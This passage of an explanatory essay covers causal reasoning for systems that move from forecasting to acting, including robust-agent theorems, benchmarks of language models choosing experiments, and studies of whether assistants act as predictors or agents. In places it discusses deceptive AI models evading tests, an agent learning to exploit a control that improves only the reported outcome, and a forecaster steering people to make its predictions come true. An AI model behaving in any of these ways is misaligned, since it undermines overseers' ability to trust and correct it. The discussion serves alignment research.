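Suppose a road freezes on 30% of winter nights. The local council salts it on 90% of freezing nights and 10% of other nights. On a freezing night, the chance of a crash is 10% without salt and 4% with it. On other nights it is 1% either way. Write F for freezing, S for salting and C for a crash:

P(F, S, C) = P(F) · P(S | F) · P(C | F, S)

If a system takes over and decides to salt every night, one deletes P(S | F), which describes the council's habit, and keeps the rest. Richens and Everitt give the general rule, the truncated factorisation formula. For any outcome in which the action takes its chosen value a,

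P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(a)) = Π P(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ), multiplying over every variable except the action.

All other outcomes get probability zero. For the road,

P(crash | do(salt)) = 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 1.9%

P(crash | do(no salt)) = 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 3.7%

A forecaster with the same records would correctly expect a crash on 3.4% of nights when the council salts and 1.4% of other nights.

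Most systems don't take the same action every time. If a system chooses by its own rule, that rule replaces the deleted factor. Suppose it salts the road whenever a roadside thermometer reads below zero, which happens on 80% of freezing nights and 10% of other nights.

| | Council decides | System salts every night | System follows the thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nights when the road freezes | 30% | 30% | 30% |
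| Crash risk on a freezing night with salt | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Share of freezing nights with salt | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| Share of salted nights when the road freezes | 79% | 30% | 77% |
| Crash risk on a salted night | 3.4% | 1.9% | 3.3% |

The system should keep the first two rows and replace the third. The last two rows combine all the mechanisms, so the system has to recalculate those rows whenever its rule changes. Under the thermometer rule, salt on the road is still a good sign of ice for a passing driver, but not for the system, which has already seen the thermometer.

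The rule requires knowing what causes what. The product P(S) · P(F | S) · P(C | F, S) also describes the council's records, and a forecaster can use it just as well. But deleting P(S) keeps P(F | S), and the crash risk with salt comes out at 3.4% again, as if salting made the road freeze. The probabilities alone don't show which product matches the causal order.

The rule also requires records of which nights were freezing, or an experiment, and the remaining mechanisms must stay the same. If drivers speed up once they know the road is always salted, P(C | F, S) will change too, as the sellers' behaviour did in Lucas's economy.

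Under these conditions, the forecaster has little to relearn. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compared models of two variables, one of which causes the other, and found that the causal model adapts many times faster when the cause changes. A forecaster that starts choosing the action makes this kind of change, because the action is a cause of the outcome.

A language model has no separate factors that a developer could delete. Splitting an agent into modules doesn't remove the problem either. According to *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026), hidden confounders can still mislead a model that predicts the agent's records accurately.

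### Why robust agents need a causal model

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that copes with enough different changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. In their setting, the agent sees some facts about its environment and makes one decision. Its regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own policy.

The changes, or shifts, are interventions on the environment, such as fixing a variable at some value, adding a constant to it, reversing it, or picking one of several such interventions at random. An agent has low regret under these shifts if its regret is at most some small number δ whichever shift occurs. The agent is told what has changed but can't retrain.

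The theorem assumes that the list of environment variables includes all common causes, although the agent needn't observe them all. It also assumes that no single policy is best in every environment, and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. Under these assumptions, for almost all tasks, anyone who knows the agent's goal and its choices under every shift can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The model is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit the weakest causal links. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model has enough information to achieve low regret.

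The blog post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* offers the intuition that, to keep its utility high whatever changes, an agent has to know how the direct causes of its utility work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

The proof uses a trick that *Math for AI safety* (2026) also describes, which is to set a hidden variable from outside with some probability and see how the agent's choice changes as that probability varies. Suppose a street seller loads either umbrellas or sunglasses each morning. Umbrellas earn $10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, while sunglasses earn $10 if it stays dry. A researcher wants to find p, the probability the seller assigns to rain if someone seeds the clouds.

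The researcher announces that someone will seed the clouds with probability q and will otherwise guarantee a dry day. The chance of rain is then q × p, and umbrellas are the better choice once it exceeds 50%. If the seller switches to umbrellas at q = 0.625, then

p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 80%.

A similar series of choices without seeding, mixed with guaranteed rain, might show that the seller puts the chance of rain at 30%. The researcher could then conclude that the seller treats seeding as a cause of rain. If the seller's choices are also the best ones available, these probabilities must be correct. A seller with a regret of up to $1 could switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69, so the researcher could only narrow p to between 73% and 89%.

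Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who judges patients' risk and then moves to a ward where everyone has received some treatment. To judge risk well there without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

The seller doesn't change the weather, and the doctor in this example only assesses patients. The theorem therefore covers forecasting but not prescribing a drug. A forecaster that had to stay accurate whatever anyone did to the hospital would need a causal model too. The forecaster in the first section didn't need one because the doctors' habits stayed the same.

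The theorem also doesn't show that any particular training produces a robust agent. As Richens and Everitt point out, an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, and by the causal hierarchy theorem, purely observational data are almost never enough to answer every causal question.

### Agents whose actions change the world

In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) later proved a similar result without assuming that decisions leave the environment unchanged. Their result covers agents such as a factory robot that moves around and transforms products. They also applied it to multi-step tasks in which the agent sees only part of the situation.

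*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a robot's push opens a door. The robot has to push ten times, but first it must commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. If a competent robot picks "more than 6" when k is 6 and "at most 7" when k is 7, a push probably opens the door about 70% of the time.

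Longer goals reveal more. If an agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on all goals with up to n steps, the estimate of a probability P is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a 50% chance and δ = 0.1, this is 24 percentage points when n is 11 and about 7 when n is 101. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

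By contrast, an agent that pursues only immediate results needn't have such a model. It can always pick the better of two buttons without an observer being able to infer from its choices how often either works, just as a hospital can rank two groups of patients correctly without knowing how much a treatment helps them. Richens and colleagues also found that adapting to new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. If two things always change together, an agent can plan without knowing which causes the other, until someone intervenes on one of them.

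Two papers extend this result to agents that randomise and see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent that randomises must still learn its environment, and that a smaller range of goals is enough for the result to hold. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average. When part of the environment is hidden, it proves only that the agent's memory must distinguish histories that lead to different predictions, not that anyone can recover the environment's full dynamics.

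Nayebi also states that the recovered model, which describes what follows an action, captures the effect of do(action) only if choosing the action amounts to an intervention. This condition matters whenever a forecaster becomes an actor, and it fails if a hidden confounder influences both the choice and the outcome. Even without a confounder, the model doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion.

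In most of these theorems, the agent knows which environment or goal it faces. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that has to work out the environment for itself. Suppose a delivery robot reaches identical corridors in two buildings, and the lift is to the left in one and to the right in the other. If its memory is the same in both buildings, it will turn left with the same probability in each, so it will go wrong at least half the time in one of them. To do well in both, it must remember something that distinguishes them.

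Likewise, if a patient is already taking the drug, a prescribing system needs a record of whether the system or a doctor chose it.

These theorems leave open how the agent uses what it has learned. Richens and colleagues caution that their proof shows only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

### Learning to experiment from someone else's records

A system that knows how to experiment can find out what causes what after it starts to act. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) provided the first evidence that a system can learn how to experiment by imitation alone. They trained a network to predict an expert's actions in a game with five variables, whose causal links changed every round. The expert first set each variable in turn and watched the others. It was then given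 one variable to maximise, and made the change that would raise that variable most.

In the training rounds, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then asked the network to maximise E in rounds where E depended most strongly on D, or on another variable that affected E through D. The network earned close to the highest possible reward.

The network could also have earned some reward with simpler methods, such as repeating whichever experiment had been followed by the highest value of E, or relying on correlations. But its choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of these methods. Follow-up tests showed that it had to intervene on the variables, not just watch them. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in any round, it learned to experiment on just those five, even for combinations it had never seen.

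This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because records of experiments aren't purely observational. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the data in a scientific paper don't become observational just because we read the paper instead of writing it. The expert also based its choices on results available to the network, so self-delusion wasn't a danger here.

Explanations made a large difference in harder games. In one, the agent saw images of objects and had to pick the odd one out by colour, shape or texture, without knowing which of these counted in that round. It could first change an object's features to test a guess. Agents learned the game much more easily when they were also trained to predict short explanations of each result.

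In another test, the correct object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the data couldn't show which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and likewise for colour and texture. The explanations thus supplied causal information that the rest of the data lacked. Presumably a false explanation would have influenced the agents just as much.

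Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters, on a text version of the game. They gave it four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered, then a new round in which the third feature mattered. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

The games had few variables, few experiments to choose from and no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues still expect active training to produce more robust strategies, partly because it is hard to learn from good examples without having one's own mistakes corrected.

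### How well language models choose experiments

Language models' training data includes far more about experiments than that small network's did, but many still choose experiments badly. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on finding which variables directly influence an outcome. The models had a budget for observations and experiments, and each experiment used more of it than an observation did. The variables had random strings for names, so background knowledge didn't help.

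In the simpler version, 94% of the errors the researchers could trace arose before the model had made any comparison that could settle the question. Suppose X raises the outcome only by raising M. Changing X then changes the outcome, and only an experiment that holds M fixed will show that X has no direct effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when it received results from experiments that held everything else fixed, and in 9 when the experiments let the other variables change.

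With a larger budget, the agent mostly ran more of the same experiments. Increasing the budget 125-fold raised the share of correct answers from 17% to 78%, but even then the agent ran a properly controlled experiment in only 15% of attempts. When given a written five-step procedure, three models ran such experiments and answered correctly in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra ran them without being told to and got every case right.

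This is a stricter test than many decisions require. Someone who only wants to raise the outcome by changing X needs to know the total effect of X, including the part that works through M. The uncontrolled experiment measures that total effect correctly.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested 12 models on a more practical task. A simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward, starts performing badly. The model has about 25 controls and 15 experiments, and must recommend a fix. It passes if the fix achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its explanation of the causes is mostly correct. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in fewer than 4%, although it was among the best models in a companion test where models were told which causal question to answer.

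The two GPT models tested the right controls in the helpful direction about 90% of the time, but only about half of their attempts included a fix that worked. In the others, they usually missed the right dose or a second control that the fix needed. Across all the models, agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. Keeping track of results was also difficult. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 41% to 56% when it could see its full history instead of only the latest result and its own notes.

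Chen and colleagues compared the agents with a simple script that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, then tests them in that order. The script found a working fix in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, though it couldn't explain the causes well. A forecaster that starts to act therefore has a reason to keep even its confounded correlations, since they can help it choose what to test first.

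Simple methods also did well in an earlier test. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), a standard statistical method for finding causes scored 42.7% at recovering causal links, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 31.7% and GPT-5.4 at 22.9%. But random guessing scored 23.6%, and the paper presents its results mainly as a check on the benchmark itself.

*Causal Discovery Bench* and *ACED* make background knowledge useless or unreliable by design. Models might do better on real problems, where textbooks narrow down the plausible causes.

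### Trials, old records and practice

The road shows what different ways of relearning cost. The cheapest is to reweight the council's old decisions. One divides each crash by the probability that the council would have made the choice it did on that kind of night. In 1,000 nights of records, there were on average 10.8 crashes on freezing nights with salt and 0.7 on other nights with salt. If the council had always salted, there would have been

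10.8 / 0.9 + 0.7 / 0.1 = 12 + 7 = 19 crashes,

which is the correct 1.9%. The same calculation for nights without salt gives

3 / 0.1 + 6.3 / 0.9 = 30 + 7 = 37 crashes.

Reweighting causes no additional crashes, but it relies heavily on rare decisions. The 3 crashes on the few freezing nights without salt are counted as 30, so the estimated benefit of salting, 1.8 percentage points, has a standard error of about 2 points. If the council had salted on every freezing night, there would be no records of what happens on those nights without salt. Reweighting also can't correct for anything that influenced the council but isn't in the records. If nobody wrote down which nights were freezing, salting will still look dangerous.

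A randomised trial solves that last problem because a coin flip decides which nights get salt, regardless of ice. After 1,000 nights the standard error is about 1 point, half as large as with reweighting. But the trial leaves half of the freezing nights unsalted and leads to about 28 crashes, compared with 21 under the council.

Liu and colleagues also note that hidden causes are a reason to prefer experiments. Their simulations had no hidden causes, and analysing observations worked very well in them. An agent with four basic statistical tools for this analysis and the smallest budget did better than an agent with no tools and a budget 125 times larger.

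The third way is practice, in which the system acts, sees the results and adjusts. The earlier experiments showed that retraining a model on its own actions can correct self-delusion. But the system learns little from practice if it never varies what it does. Under the thermometer rule, crashes happen on 3.3% of salted nights and 1.8% of the others, so salt looks harmful again. The system needs to compare salted and unsalted nights with the same thermometer reading, but it always makes the same choice at a given reading.

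If the forecaster randomly skips the salt on 5% of the nights when the thermometer reads below zero, it adds fewer than one crash per 1,000 nights. But only about 15 of those 1,000 nights would be cold nights without salt, so learning would take many winters.

Practice is more attractive where mistakes do little harm, as in a simulation or a program that a computer can test immediately. It can also improve the choice of experiments. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes a system that learned from preferences between possible experiments in simulated environments. Without being told to, it came to aim 99.8% of its interventions at the direct causes of variables with two or more causes, as causal theory recommends.

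None of these methods can correct a wrong measure of success. One of the nine kinds of system in *ACED* has a control that improves the reported outcome but not the true one. That control would look effective in a trial that measured only the reported outcome, and an agent practicing with the same measure would learn to use it.

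## Whether trained assistants still behave as forecasters

A system can replace other people's habits with its own rule only if it can distinguish its own choices from theirs. This is simple for a program that controls road salting, but harder for a language model assistant, which was first trained to predict text written by many people. People disagree about whether an assistant's replies are its own acts or forecasts of what some character would write.

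### The assistant as a predicted character

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued in *Simulators* that a model trained only to predict text is a simulator. Janus compared it to the laws of physics, which determine how objects change but aren't objects themselves. The characters in its text, which Janus calls simulacra, can have goals, but the model doesn't share them. For example, it will write an ambitious villain's downfall if such stories usually end that way.

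Janus denies that a text predictor is an agent, mainly because of how it is trained. In pretraining, nobody samples the model's outputs or evaluates what they lead to, so training doesn't shape it to prefer some consequences over others. Janus wouldn't expect it to try to make text more predictable or stop people from switching it off, as an agent that wanted to predict well would.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) illustrate this view with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may never settle on one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates the final reply, it may reveal a different object that also fits. They argue that the chatbot similarly maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than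 committing to one.

The paper is about base models, so its conclusions may not hold after post-training. The paper also notes that a chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue, as current reasoning models can.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the view to post-trained models. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training refines one of the characters a base model can simulate, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with this character. When someone started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI. It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that goal. Researchers have also found that an internal pattern associated with the Assistant already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful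 human characters. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and leave open whether a model might have goals apart from the Assistant's.

The opposing view starts from the same point about training that Janus makes. In post-training, developers usually train the model only on the assistant's side of a conversation, and often select its outputs for success or approval instead of likelihood. In reinforcement learning, the consequences of the model's outputs determine what it learns. G. and Lindsey (2026) suggest in *From Simulation to Enaction* that such a model may move from simulating the Assistant to "enacting" it, meaning that it treats the Assistant's words as its own actions and recognises that they determine what it will read next.

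The two views differ on what a model should infer from its own replies. If the assistant is a forecast of a character, its earlier replies are good evidence of which character it is, but if it is an agent, treating them as evidence about hidden facts is self-delusion.

### How a predictor and an agent would differ

A predictor should react more strongly than an agent to news about what similar systems do. Suppose a model is deceiving its developers, and someone gives it proof that most deceptive AIs with similar training want to make as much money as possible. A predictor that is working out what a deceptive AI would do should switch to that goal, while an agent with a different goal has no reason to adopt it.

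Nobody can measure a deceptive model's goal directly, but the same reasoning applies to models that behave helpfully. Information about what most helpful AIs do should change a predictor's behaviour more than an agent's. An agent should still respond somewhat, because what other helpful AIs do is evidence of what helps people. A test that gives models this information can therefore only show which of them is more like a predictor, and it works only if they believe the information.

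A predictor should also show traces of every character it considers possible. Suppose developers try to convince a deceptive model that testing is over, and 1% of deceptive AIs would fall for this and misbehave. An agent that is one of the other 99% will behave well however often the developers repeat the trick, if it reacts the same way each time. A predictor that averages over deceptive AIs has about a 1% chance of misbehaving each time, so it has a 99% chance of misbehaving at least once in 500 attempts.

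The easiest test is to fill a prompt with bad answers that the model appears to have given. An agent with the goal of answering well should still do so, while a predictor should infer that the assistant it is predicting is bad and continue with more bad answers. Suppose the predictor initially assigns a 95% chance to the assistant being careful and getting 2% of answers wrong, and a 5% chance to it being careless and getting half of them wrong. By Bayes' rule, the predictor's forecasts should change as follows.

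| Answers so far | Chance that the assistant is careless | Chance that the next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4% |
| One, wrong | 57% | 29% |
| Two, both wrong | 97% | 49% |

A careful agent would still get only 2% of its answers wrong.

The same tendency could make predictors easier to control. If a prompt contains only small, local changes to a program, a predictor will tend to make more small changes, while an agent trained to speed up programs might make a sweeping change that removes a safety check. If a predictor is forecasting what a deceptive AI would write, developers could try to fix this by changing the prompt. That would have much less effect on an agent that is itself deceptive.

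### Results of the bad-answer test

Sinha and colleagues in effect ran this test in their experiment with running totals. The models that reasoned first passed, and those that answered immediately failed. The researchers suspect that the failure is a result of pretraining. Conversation length explains only part of it. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even when every earlier total was correct, and it fell further as the researchers added more errors.

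*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) attributes the success of the Qwen3 reasoning models to their thinking mode, which users can switch on and off. The same model can thus fail the test in one mode and pass it in the other, so "predictor" and "agent" may describe ways of running a model better than kinds of model. The difficulty of each step also matters. The paper found that models could maintain a simple counter, which goes up by one at each step, under conditions where they got the running total wrong.

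The test can also mislead. An agent might give more wrong answers because it takes the earlier ones as a sign that the user wants them, for instance as part of a joke. And a model can pass merely by working out each answer without considering the earlier ones, as the reasoning models seem to have done.

### A model's confidence in its own words

G. and Lindsey looked for signs of enaction in the probabilities that models assign to the next token. They measured how spread out these are by their entropy:

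H = −Σ p · ln p, summing over all the tokens that could come next.

Entropy, measured in nats, is zero if the model is certain, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 2.30 if ten are. For a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text. The web text figure is equivalent to a choice between about six equally likely tokens.

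Chat replies and web pages differ in many ways, so the researchers also gave five post-trained models the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and had each model process all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The result can't be due to one model writing unusually predictable text, because then the other models would also have had their lowest entropy on that model's text. Presenting the text as the assistant's turn lowered Llama's entropy further, but Llama also had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text when it was presented as the user's turn or without chat formatting.

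G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower overall when a model processes its own output than when it processes other text. In the closer comparison, the difference grew with model size, from essentially none at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. For small models, the overall ratio presumably reflects the chat format more than who wrote the text.

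The base version of Llama had about the same entropy on all the answers. This isn't conclusive, because the post-trained version had written the answers that counted as Llama's own. OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, allowed a better test because its developers have published versions from each stage of training. The researchers had each version process its own answers.

| Latest stage of training | What that stage does | Lower entropy on the model's own answers? |
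|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Teaches the model to predict text | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teaches it to imitate example responses | Only in the assistant's turn |
| Direct preference optimization | Favours the better of two responses | Yes, in every format |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Rewards answers that a program can check | Yes, with a somewhat larger difference |

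It is surprising that the effect appears before reinforcement learning, since the two earlier stages don't train the model on its own current outputs. G. and Lindsey suggest that repeated training on the assistant's turn makes the model more confident in that turn, and that a mechanism already in the base model then amplifies this confidence.

That mechanism involves surprise, which for a token is S = −ln P(token). Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%. The surprise is 0.11 for the likely word and 2.30 for the unlikely one. If the model samples the word from these probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy, 0.33. If another writer uses the unlikely word half the time, the average surprise is 1.20.

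To see how surprise affects later predictions, the researchers added different tokens to fixed texts and measured the entropy of the next prediction, H′. The results approximately followed

(H′ − H) / H = a · (S − H) / H + β.

The entropy of the next prediction tended to rise after a token that was more surprising than expected and to fall after one that was less surprising than expected. The slope a was similar for base and post-trained models. The constant β was near zero for both on web text, but strongly negative when the post-trained model was starting a reply, so entropy there tended to fall even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

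G. and Lindsey also found an internal pattern of activity that tracks surprise. Pushing activity towards higher surprise raised the model's entropy, which suggests that this pattern helps cause the effect. They don't know how the model detects that a text is its own, or whether surprise accounts for all of the difference.

### Deciding what to write about

Post-trained models also seem to choose a topic before they begin to write. When G. and Lindsey asked Llama 50 times to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, the post-trained version repeated the same choice much more often than the base version, as it did for all eight kinds of topic they tested. When they started the post-trained model's reply with "Haggis is", the rest of the reply had higher entropy than when the user had asked about haggis, whereas in the base model it had lower entropy.

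A model can strongly favour one answer without having privately chosen it, and Shanahan and colleagues thought a chatbot playing twenty questions makes no such choice. But another experiment suggests that the model does store an intention. The researchers told Llama that they might have written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to judge whether they had. For five topics where they had, the probability of a correct answer was 56% to 99%. They then replaced the information the model had stored while reading the open question with what it stored when asked directly about the inserted topic. The probability fell below 1% for four of the topics and to 16% for the fifth. Changing only the part of the stored information related to surprise had no effect, so this judgement must use a different mechanism from the one that affects entropy.

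Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found something similar in Claude models. He asked a model for the first word that came to mind, but inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked about the word, the model usually called it an accident. When he also added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the answer, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes invented a reason. Adding the pattern after the answer didn't have this effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but Lindsey stresses that such abilities are very unreliable.

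### Recognising an output and treating it as a choice

Post-trained models thus recognise their own output in the sense that they process it differently from other text. This recognition may be shallow. A model's own text consists mostly of words that it found likely, so familiarity could explain much of the drop in entropy, even if nothing in the model represents that it wrote the text.

A model that fully recognises its own outputs may still fail to treat them as interventions. In the prize-or-frog problem, a model can know that it opened the box itself and still be certain of finding the prize, a forecast with zero entropy. The correct forecast is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so low entropy here would be a sign of self-delusion.

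Low entropy is more reasonable when the model is choosing the next token itself. Someone who has planned a sentence can predict its ending better than a listener can. A model that can predict its own later choices is also less likely to plan as if an average author will write the rest. But the experiments don't separate confidence about the model's words from confidence about the world. Questions such as how vaccines work don't involve a hidden fact that a human author would know and the model wouldn't.

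A direct test could present a model with the same statement from two sources. For example, a sentence naming the author of an anonymous paper could come from a person who knew the author or from the model's own guess. A model that treats its outputs as interventions should become more confident about the author only when the person wrote it. Tests of models that use tools would also be useful, since these models' own commands alternate with results from outside, and they should learn about the world only from the results. G. and Lindsey didn't study such tasks, and their models were well behind the best ones available.

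### Whether acting makes a model worse at predicting

If post-training makes models more confident about their own text, it may also make them worse at predicting text written by others. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts as poorly as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens.

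The post-trained versions had higher perplexity than the base versions on web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and recent news. They also did worse on conversations with assistants, the text most like their own training. Li and colleagues then trained both versions further on each kind of text, and the base versions generally remained better. This suggests that post-training had weakened the ability to predict text, rather than only masking it with a new writing style.

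Acting well can conflict with predicting well. Suppose half of all people begin their emails with "Hi" and half with "Hello". A forecaster should give each word a probability of 50%, which results in a perplexity of 2. An assistant can begin every email with "Hello" without harm, but if it therefore gives "Hello" a probability of 99%, its perplexity on other people's emails will be about 10.

Post-trained models do repeat themselves in this way. Li and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. On average, a prompt's most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60 of its 100 responses. Long passages often recurred in the same order, with more varied text in between. Li and colleagues call these passages anchor spans and suggest that they serve as an outline.

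Some researchers argue that a model of fixed size can't avoid some trade-off between predicting text and acting. An agent that pursues a distant goal needs its own later actions to be predictable, while a forecaster has to preserve the uncertainty in what people write. They suggest that a system could use one model to predict and another to act.

This argument is strongest for a model that can't tell when it is acting. A model that can tell might be confident in its own turn and remain uncertain elsewhere. The results from G. and Lindsey suggest this, because entropy fell mainly in the assistant's turn and on the model's own text. The post-trained model's internal representations of web text also stayed close to the base model's. Even in the older models, Li and colleagues found that post-training made predictions slightly more spread out on human text.

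The evidence on newer models covers only half of the trade-off. Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3 are all more confident about their own text than about other models' text, which is consistent with the results from older models. But G. and Lindsey measured how spread out the predictions were, not how accurate they were, so their results don't show whether these models predict human text worse than their base versions do. Later post-training methods may have reduced or increased the loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues found. A model could also get worse at predicting the next word of a web page without getting worse at forecasting events, or the reverse.

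### When a model's beliefs and actions disagree

A model can also hold the right belief and fail to act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. At each step, it saw a text map of the whole grid, reasoned about it and chose one of four directions. The researchers analysed 3,194 moves from 200 games.

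They estimated the model's beliefs by training small classifiers to read its position, and whether it had the key and the door was open, from its internal activity. They inferred how much it valued each situation from the moves it made. The belief-action gap is then

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move,

with both values calculated from the estimated beliefs.

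Suppose the classifiers put the model in cell A with 60% probability and in cell B with 40%. Moving left is worth 1 in A and nothing in B, while moving right is worth 0.8 in B and nothing in A. The expected values are 0.60 for left and 0.32 for right, so a model that moves right has a gap of 0.28. If it knew its cell, it could expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, which is 0.32 more than moving left. The method therefore measures the loss from acting against one's beliefs (0.28) separately from the loss from not knowing the cell (0.32).

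The researchers compared the model's normal moves with moves they forced it to make before it had reasoned.

| Average over all moves | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Value of knowing the exact situation | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Entropy of the estimated belief | 1.49 | 2.09 |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its estimated beliefs, even though those beliefs became less precise. The gap also fell, from 0.51 to 0.29, when the researchers counted only moves for which the classifiers were right both times.

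These numbers depend heavily on the inferred values, which were not very accurate. In new situations, the inferred values predicted 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Part of the gap may therefore come from errors about what the model valued, and part of the improvement after reasoning may come from those errors getting smaller. Direct questions give simpler evidence. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway, though three examples don't show how common this is.

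Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. If the model stated its decision, it usually did so hundreds of tokens later. It often changed its preference before settling, but rarely because it had corrected a mistake about the grid. Only 14 of 682 changes coincided with any of its six reports about the current situation going from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

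The text of its reasoning had much more influence. The researchers took partial reasoning from one decision and inserted it into another where the model had chosen a different move. On average, the model then gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move from the inserted reasoning and 13% to 17% to its original move. In another test, they added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. This changed its preference in every case where it had been less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure.

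The prompt contained the correct map throughout, and reasoning about a different situation is no evidence about this one. A text predictor would still continue such reasoning with the move it leads to, whereas an agent should notice that the reasoning doesn't fit the map. However, the researchers required an immediate answer, which gave the model little chance to notice. Reasoning may protect a model from errors in its earlier answers, but here the model also followed errors that someone else had put into the reasoning.

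## Proposals to keep forecasters from becoming actors

Instead of correcting a forecaster once it starts to act, developers could build a system that only answers questions, often called an oracle or a tool, and leave every decision to people. If the hospital's forecaster never prescribes anything, it can go on predicting that 33% of treated patients will die, and nobody has to work out which of its beliefs to revise. But this works only if training doesn't teach the system to influence events through its answers, and it also depends on what people do with those answers.

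### When training rewards steering

*Predictors as Agents*, a blog post, imagines an AI lab where a system learns to predict what a video camera in the lab will record, and the staff consult its forecasts. Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him, so he checks what she will do. If the system predicts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. Since either forecast would come true, the post argues that the system would output whichever one gave it the better score, and that a very capable system might find forecasts that make people behave in extremely predictable ways. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores the same worry, and its characters disagree about what training would produce.

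The post now opens with a retraction. Suppose the model forecasts a denunciation 70% of the time and support 30% of the time. If every forecast comes true, 70% of the recorded outcomes are denunciations, so training the model to match the record leaves the proportions unchanged, even if support is easier to predict in detail.

The retraction is right about models that learn to match a record, but other kinds of training do reward steering. Let p be the forecast probability of an event and q its true probability. The expected squared error is

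L(p, q) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

If the forecast influences the event, q depends on p, and we can write it as f(p). A small increase in p then changes the error at the rate

dL/dp = 2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p) · f′(p).

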